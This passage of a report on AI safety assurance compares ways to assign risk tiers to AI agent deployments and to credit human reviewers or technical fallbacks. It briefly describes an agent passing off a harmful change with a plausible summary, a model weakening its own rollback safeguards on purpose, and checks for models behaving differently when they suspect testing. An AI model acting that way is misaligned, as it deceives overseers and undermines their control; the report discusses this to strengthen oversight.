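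Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and wanted the leading companies to aim for AAL-2 soon. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more auditing, but the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

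An AAL measures confidence in the audit, whereas an ASIL measures how much assurance a function needs. A company could pass an AAL-3 audit that found serious problems, and a harmless tool could come from a company that nobody has audited. The two scales work together if the deployment's tier determines the audit level a buyer asks for. The cost is then easier to justify because many buyers depend on the same model, and a $500,000 audit shared among 1,000 deployments costs $500 per deployment.

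Audit findings also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues want them to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, because a change to a model or its software could make an accurate report misleading within days. AAL-2 auditors would also check that the company has deployed the model they examined.

### Evidence for three tiers

The table below is an illustrative synthesis, and no standard prescribes its contents. The number of trials increases tenfold at each tier, as in IEC 61508. A large deployment may need more trials, because even a very low failure rate can produce many mistakes a day.

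| Evidence | Low tier | Middle tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Agent that labels internal documents | Agent that issues small refunds | Agent that changes hospital medication orders |
| Safety argument | Short list of hazards and limits | Safety case that answers the main doubts | Safety case that outside critics have tried to refute |
| Clean trials on varied, realistic tasks | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
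| Check for test recognition | Developer's published results | Comparison of behavior with and without signs of suspicion | The same comparison, plus a shadow trial on live work |
| Technical protection | Restricted permissions | Guard that the agent has failed to bypass in tests | Guard built to the strictest conventional software standard |
| Independent review | Colleague who did not build the system | Separate team | Outside organization with power to block release |
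| Audit of the model's developer | None | AAL-1 | AAL-2, or AAL-3 once available |
| When to repeat the work | Each new model | Each new model, tool or permission | Any change to the system, with continuous monitoring between changes |

A company may be unable to obtain the high-tier evidence, especially if its agent's task is too open-ended to specify. It could then narrow the deployment until a lower tier applies. For example, it could remove the hospital agent's permission to change orders and let it only retrieve records a doctor requests. If the company needs the agent to change orders, the missing evidence is a reason not to deploy it yet.

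## Ways to set tiers when human control is uncertain

A company can usually estimate severity and exposure from an AI system's permissions and logs. It often has no figure for controllability, because few companies have measured how well their staff catch an agent's mistakes. It can still set a tier in at least five ways: by giving full credit to anyone who could step in, giving no credit, giving credit only for measured success, crediting a technical fallback instead of the person, or raising the tier as the system becomes more autonomous.

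### Three deployments to compare

The ratings below are illustrative and assume a severity scale that covers economic loss.

| Deployment | Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's assistant that pays refunds of up to $50 | Customers find wording that tricks it, and a day's wrong refunds exceed $5,000 | S1 | E4 | An employee checks the day's refunds before the money leaves overnight |
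| Coding agent with access to live systems | It permanently deletes customer data | S3 | E3 | A developer approves each command |
| Frontier model used throughout its developer | A faulty change takes down a cloud service that hospitals rely on | S3 | E4 | Staff review some of its work, and some tasks run unattended |

The refund assistant gets E4 because customers ask for refunds all day. The coding agent gets E3 because commands on live systems make up a few percent of its work.

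The cloud failure is based on a scenario in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. An agent changes settings such as traffic limits and submits the change with a plausible summary. The change passes automated tests and a reviewer approves it, but an ordinary rise in traffic then sets off a chain of failures.

### Full credit for an override

Under Braband and Schäbe's rule, an assistance system that a human can always override normally needs no integrity level, although a hazard and risk analysis must confirm this. This is equivalent to a C0 rating in the car standard. If all three deployments count as assistance systems, they all get QM, because someone can cancel the refunds, reject the command or shut down the model.

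The rule makes most sense for tools that only advise. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that drafts earnings call summaries, which analysts publish under their own names. Requiring a safety case for every such tool would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

People who can override a system may not do so in time. If each step down the scale permits ten times as many failures, people must stop 99% of failures to justify moving the refund assistant from ASIL B, its grade without human control, to QM. The same move requires stopping 99.9% for the coding agent, which would otherwise be ASIL C, and 99.99% for the frontier model, which would otherwise be ASIL D. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026)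 argues that even AI components rated QM can create hazards, and that developers should evaluate them under the companion standard ISO 21448.

Limiting the rule to systems that cannot act on their own would exclude all three deployments here. Such systems can still do harm through bad advice, as when wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate. Full credit is therefore reasonable only where a wrong suggestion would be obvious or harmless.

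### No credit without evidence

The opposite rule assumes C3 unless someone shows otherwise. The refund assistant then scores 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 (ASIL B), the coding agent 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 (ASIL C), and the frontier model 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 (ASIL D).

This assumption is a sensible starting point because people have been poor at catching AI errors in most tests. If it is too pessimistic, the company wastes money, but wrongly giving full credit for human control could get someone hurt. Some recent proposals leave human control out of the tier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers by how bad the consequences would be and whether people could recover from them. Healthcare is "critical", while deploying code and managing financial accounts are both "high". If issuing refunds counts as managing accounts, the refund assistant gets the same tier as the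 coding agent, which seems too coarse.

Assuming C3 everywhere can lead to unnecessary safety work. The car standard's table has 12 combinations of severity and exposure. If people can easily control the failure (C1), nine of them are QM. At C3, only three are. A company whose staff can easily control failures would therefore do special safety work for six combinations that don't need it, and would have less to spend on its most dangerous systems. It would also get the same tiers as a competitor with no reviewers.

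Human review could still count later as part of the evidence that the system meets its grade, as a backup sensor does in a car. A company with well-tested reviewers could include their catch rate in its safety case. This keeps some of the reward for good supervision, but less than a lower tier would, because the company still has to do the rest of the work for the higher grade.

### Credit earned in trials

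Under an earned-credit rule, a company can lower the tier only after trials with its actual staff, workload and model, and the credit lapses when any of these changes.

Hsu and colleagues' working draft, written with the non-profit MLCommons, comes close to this rule. Under the draft, a bank may claim that people approve an agent's every material action only if the approval logs support the claim. The logs should show that reviewers take time over approvals, edit some proposals and reject others. If they show reflexive approval, the bank has to reclassify the agent as one that handles whole tasks and asks for help when it is unsure. The draft also suggests measuring how many wrong proposals the reviewers catch by planting some and blocking them before they take effect. Ghanem's simpler check is whether operators ever override a machine known to make mistakes, since those who never do are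 not reviewing it.

Suppose the retailer runs its refund assistant in ten countries, with one employee checking each country's refunds every day. Over a month, the retailer plants 29 batches of bad refunds, about three per employee, and the employees catch them all. That supports C2 for these ten people, so the sum falls to 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, or ASIL A. The closest evidence for the coding agent is the trial with Anthropic's testers, so it stays at C3 and ASIL C. No known trial covers the frontier model's many uses, so it stays at ASIL D.

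Earned credit comes closest to what a controllability rating is supposed to mean, but it is difficult to administer. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works, and notes that such experiments require substantial expertise in user studies. The trials also have to be frequent. In Hsu and colleagues' coding-agent example, the claim expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. To support C1, the retailer would need 299 planted batches a month, or nearly one per employee per day, which makes C1 impractical for a company this size.

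A company that finds the trials too expensive can skip them and accept C3, so only companies that want a better rating than C3 have to run them. Frequent trials will also probably make employees check more carefully, because they know that a planted batch arrives every week or two. This extra alertness would make the result of a single trial too optimistic, but it becomes part of the protection if the company keeps planting mistakes at the same rate.

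### Credit for a technical fallback

When setting a tier, a company can also count a tested fallback, such as limited permissions, delayed execution or rollback, instead of relying on the reviewer. Shinde and colleagues do this for driverless vehicles with their "transferability" rating.

For software agents, Ghanem proposes an "action envelope" that an accountable person sets in advance. Within this envelope, the software may take reversible actions at full speed, and people audit a sample afterwards. Other actions require approval or are unavailable to the software. For example, a security agent could block a suspicious network source if the block expires automatically, but it would need approval to probe a live system for weaknesses.

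*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "autonomy envelope" that limits the agent's level of autonomy, the actions and tools it may use, and how far it may proceed before a checkpoint. If conditions move outside those the system is certified for, the system restricts the plan or hands over to a human. A company could not count the handover as a technical fallback, because it would depend on the untested person this rule is meant to replace.

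Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-designed agent with a tested safe state but no human approval may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable human. Engineers can test such a fallback thousands of times, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

As with driverless vehicles, this credit can be circular, because the lower grade may remove the requirement to build the fallback well. The solution is to give the fallback the original grade and lower only the model's. The retailer's payment system could stop all refunds once the day's total reaches $5,000. If tests justify treating that limit as equivalent to C1, the assistant scores 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, or QM, while engineers build the limit to ASIL B. Tested backups that the coding agent cannot reach would lower its score to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, or ASIL A, and the backup system would have to meet ASIL C.

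Backups help only with harm that people can undo. Hsu and colleagues rank 12 kinds of action largely by reversibility. Drafting a memo is fully reversible, blocking a bank card is partly reversible, and sending a wire transfer is irreversible. If the coding agent could also publish customer data, backups would not undo that harm. That event would stay at C3 and, with the same severity and exposure, at ASIL C. Since a component takes its worst grade, the whole agent would stay at ASIL C until the company blocked it from sending data outside.

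For the frontier model, a gradual rollout with automatic rollback would be a natural fallback for the cloud failure, but *Lessons from External Review* points out that a developer may use its own AI to build and evaluate the systems meant to constrain AI. A model that helps write the rollback software could weaken it, by mistake or on purpose. The grade should therefore stay at ASIL D unless the company keeps the model away from that software and tests the rollback independently.

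### A surcharge for autonomy

The last approach raises the tier as a system gains freedom to act. A simple version replaces the controllability class with an autonomy score. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) provide a suitable scale in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*: 1 if a human is involved in every action, 2 if the agent acts but a human can intervene, and 3 if nobody oversees it in real time. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* also treats autonomy as the counterpart of controllability.

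The refund assistant pays refunds on its own, but an employee can intervene, so it scores 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, or ASIL A. A developer approves the coding agent's every command, so it scores 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, also ASIL A. Some of the frontier model's tasks run unattended, so it scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D.

An assessor can read most of these scores from a system's settings, without a trial on people. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to testing by requiring more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. The paper presents this as a design requirement and does not show that it improves safety.

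The coding agent's ASIL A rating shows a serious flaw in the scoring. The agent gets the lowest autonomy score because a developer approves every command, even though most people in Anthropic's trial approved the dangerous one. The autonomy score is meant to raise the tier of more autonomous systems, but here it lowers the agent's tier because of a reviewer whose reliability hasn't been tested.

An example in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* has a similar weakness. A system decides whether a law applies to a situation described by someone with little legal training. The framework rates it high risk because it is fully automated and a mistake could have serious consequences. If the user had to confirm each answer, its autonomy level would fall, even though the user would be no better at spotting mistakes.

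Assessors can avoid this by scoring the software's authority and ignoring the approvals around it, much as the US military standard does. An agent that can run commands on live systems would then score 3 whether or not a developer clicks "approve", and the coding agent would return to ASIL C.

ARC is stricter than this simple version. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, and a single 3, or the highest autonomy level, puts the agent in the top tier. Coding assistants connected to production systems belong in that tier, where the recommended controls include outside validation and continuous monitoring. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That principle is sound for severity, since a short memory does not make a system that can kill any safer. But four of their seven example agents end up in the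 top tier and none in the lowest, and even a code-autocomplete tool is in the middle. When most systems are in the top tier, the tiers give little help in deciding where to spend a limited budget.

ARC's scores are also open to dispute. The example payment agent is in the middle tier partly because it gets a 1 for "action authority", a score meant for systems that only read or advise. A 3 is for full authority to execute transactions, which arguably fits an agent that makes payments, and would move it to the top tier. The retailer could therefore defend either tier for its refund assistant.

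### Where the results agree and differ

| Rule | Refund assistant | Coding agent | Frontier model | Easiest way to get a lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | QM | QM | QM | Add an override |
| No credit | 8, ASIL B | 9, ASIL C | 10, ASIL D | Remove permissions or limit use |
| Earned credit | 7, ASIL A | 9, ASIL C | 10, ASIL D | Improve and test the reviewers |
| Technical fallback | 6, QM, with the payment limit at ASIL B | 7, ASIL A, with the backups at ASIL C | 10, ASIL D | Build and test a better fallback |
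| Autonomy surcharge | 7, ASIL A | 7, ASIL A | 10, ASIL D | Add approval steps |

Four of the five rules put the frontier model at ASIL D. Nobody has good evidence that people or an independent fallback would stop its failures, so nothing justifies lowering the tier for controllability. A narrower view of its exposure (E3) would lower all four results to ASIL C. For this deployment, the company would do better to focus on assessing severity and exposure than on choosing a rule.

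The choice of method matters most for the coding agent, whose grade ranges from QM to ASIL C. The agent can do severe harm, human approval may be less effective than it appears, and backups cover only some of that harm. The refund assistant's grade also varies, but a bad choice would at worst cause a modest loss or some unnecessary testing.

### Nominal reviewers and other incentives

Suppose that lowering the coding agent from ASIL C to ASIL A saves a company $300,000 a year in assurance work, and that a reviewer costs $80,000 a year. If the rule counts approvals, the company gains $220,000 a year by hiring a reviewer who catches nothing. Under earned credit, it saves nothing on assurance until the reviewer passes a trial. With no credit, even an excellent reviewer doesn't lower the tier, so the company has a financial reason to hire one only if its own expected losses fall by more than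 $80,000 a year. It may decide not to hire one if most of the harm would fall on its customers.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls supervision that exists only on paper "fictional human oversight". It proposes replacing claims that a human is in the loop with tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection to judge for themselves. Protection matters because, as Habli and colleagues note, people struggle to oversee AI in organizations where they don't feel safe disagreeing with it.

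The law can also encourage nominal reviewers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, where the test is whether a human was in the decision chain, with the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision can satisfy the Article 22 test while providing no oversight. There may be more oversight when a person monitors the system from outside and steps in when necessary.

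Companies can also game the measurements. If an assessor looks at how long reviewers take, a company can make the approve button wait 20 seconds. If the assessor looks at rejections, staff can reject a few proposals at random. A catch rate is harder to fake, but a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake. Assessors running a trial therefore also have to count how many good proposals the reviewer rejects. Staff who lose pay for missing a planted mistake have a reason to reject too many proposals. Hsu and colleagues want labor protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people.

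More approvals can make a system less safe. Ghanem argues that approving every action at high volume makes reviewers complacent and catches fewer mistakes than setting tight limits on what the system can do and auditing a sample of its actions. A rule that rewards approval steps may therefore encourage companies to move staff from useful audits to routine approvals.

### Who should set the tier

The team that builds an agent knows it best but usually gains most from a low tier, so it should supply the facts and someone else should approve the rating. Ghanem gives that authority to a named owner who accepts the remaining risk and is organizationally independent of the builders. *Lessons from External Review* recommends that outside reviewers rate the system before seeing the developer's rating, to avoid being influenced by it, and then compare the two.

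How independent the rater should be can depend on the stakes. A colleague from another team could rate the refund assistant in an afternoon, while outside reviewers with access to the frontier model's tools, permissions and logs should rate that system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes "autonomy certificates", which would assign part of this job to an outside body.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish claims that a bank has only written down, claims it has tested itself, and claims that an independent assessor has tested. An agent gets the level of its weakest part, so independent tests of its permissions cannot make up for an untested claim about its reviewers. If nobody has specified the agent's limits or what happens when it fails, the bank has to fix that, suspend the agent or document that it accepts the high risk. The draft doesn't specify who would qualify as an independent assessor.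 Hsu and colleagues propose checking whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words. If they wouldn't, one institution's ratings would be of little use to the other.

A language model should not set the tier alone. Wu and colleagues compared 18 language-model configurations with a few fixed rules, such as rating severity S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules beat 12 configurations on severity and 13 on controllability. They did worse than all 18 on exposure but still beat five on the final ASIL. The test covered car hazards, so models may do better or worse when rating software agents. A company that uses a model to draft its ratings should at least check that the model outperforms a few fixed rules.

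### When to rate again

A tier can go out of date without anyone deciding to change the deployment, for example when a supplier updates the model. *Lessons from External Review* lists model updates, jumps in capability, wider deployment and new information about threats as reasons to reassess a safety case. Liu and colleagues add new integrations and wider access to data to these reasons. Ghanem would remeasure the overlap between the reviewer's errors and the agent's whenever either model changes.

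Repeating everything after each small update would be wasteful. Hsu and colleagues therefore separate changes that void a claim, changes that need partial retesting, and changes with no effect. The table below applies that idea to severity, exposure and controllability as an illustration:

| Change | What to reconsider | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | Controllability and fallback | Repeat the trials with the new model's own kinds of mistakes |
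| New tool, permission or data source | Severity and exposure | Redo the list of hazardous events |
| Ten times as many actions | Exposure and reviewers' workload | Recalculate exposure and repeat the human trial |
| Fewer or less experienced reviewers | Controllability | Return to C3 until the new team passes a trial |
| Logs show reflexive approval | Controllability | Return to C3 at once |
| Incident or near miss | All three | Check whether the original ratings predicted it |

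Shared platforms make this more urgent. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on one internal platform. They propose rating the platform, with a limit on what any agent built on it can do. If an agent breaches the limit, the ratings of all agents that rely on that limit become void. Voiding them could badly disrupt a bank, but the limit those agents relied on for protection would have just failed.

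Credit for human control should expire automatically. Otherwise, the team that benefits from the lower tier has to report that its reviewers have left or its model has changed. If the retailer misses its monthly trial, the refund assistant should return from ASIL A to ASIL B the next day.
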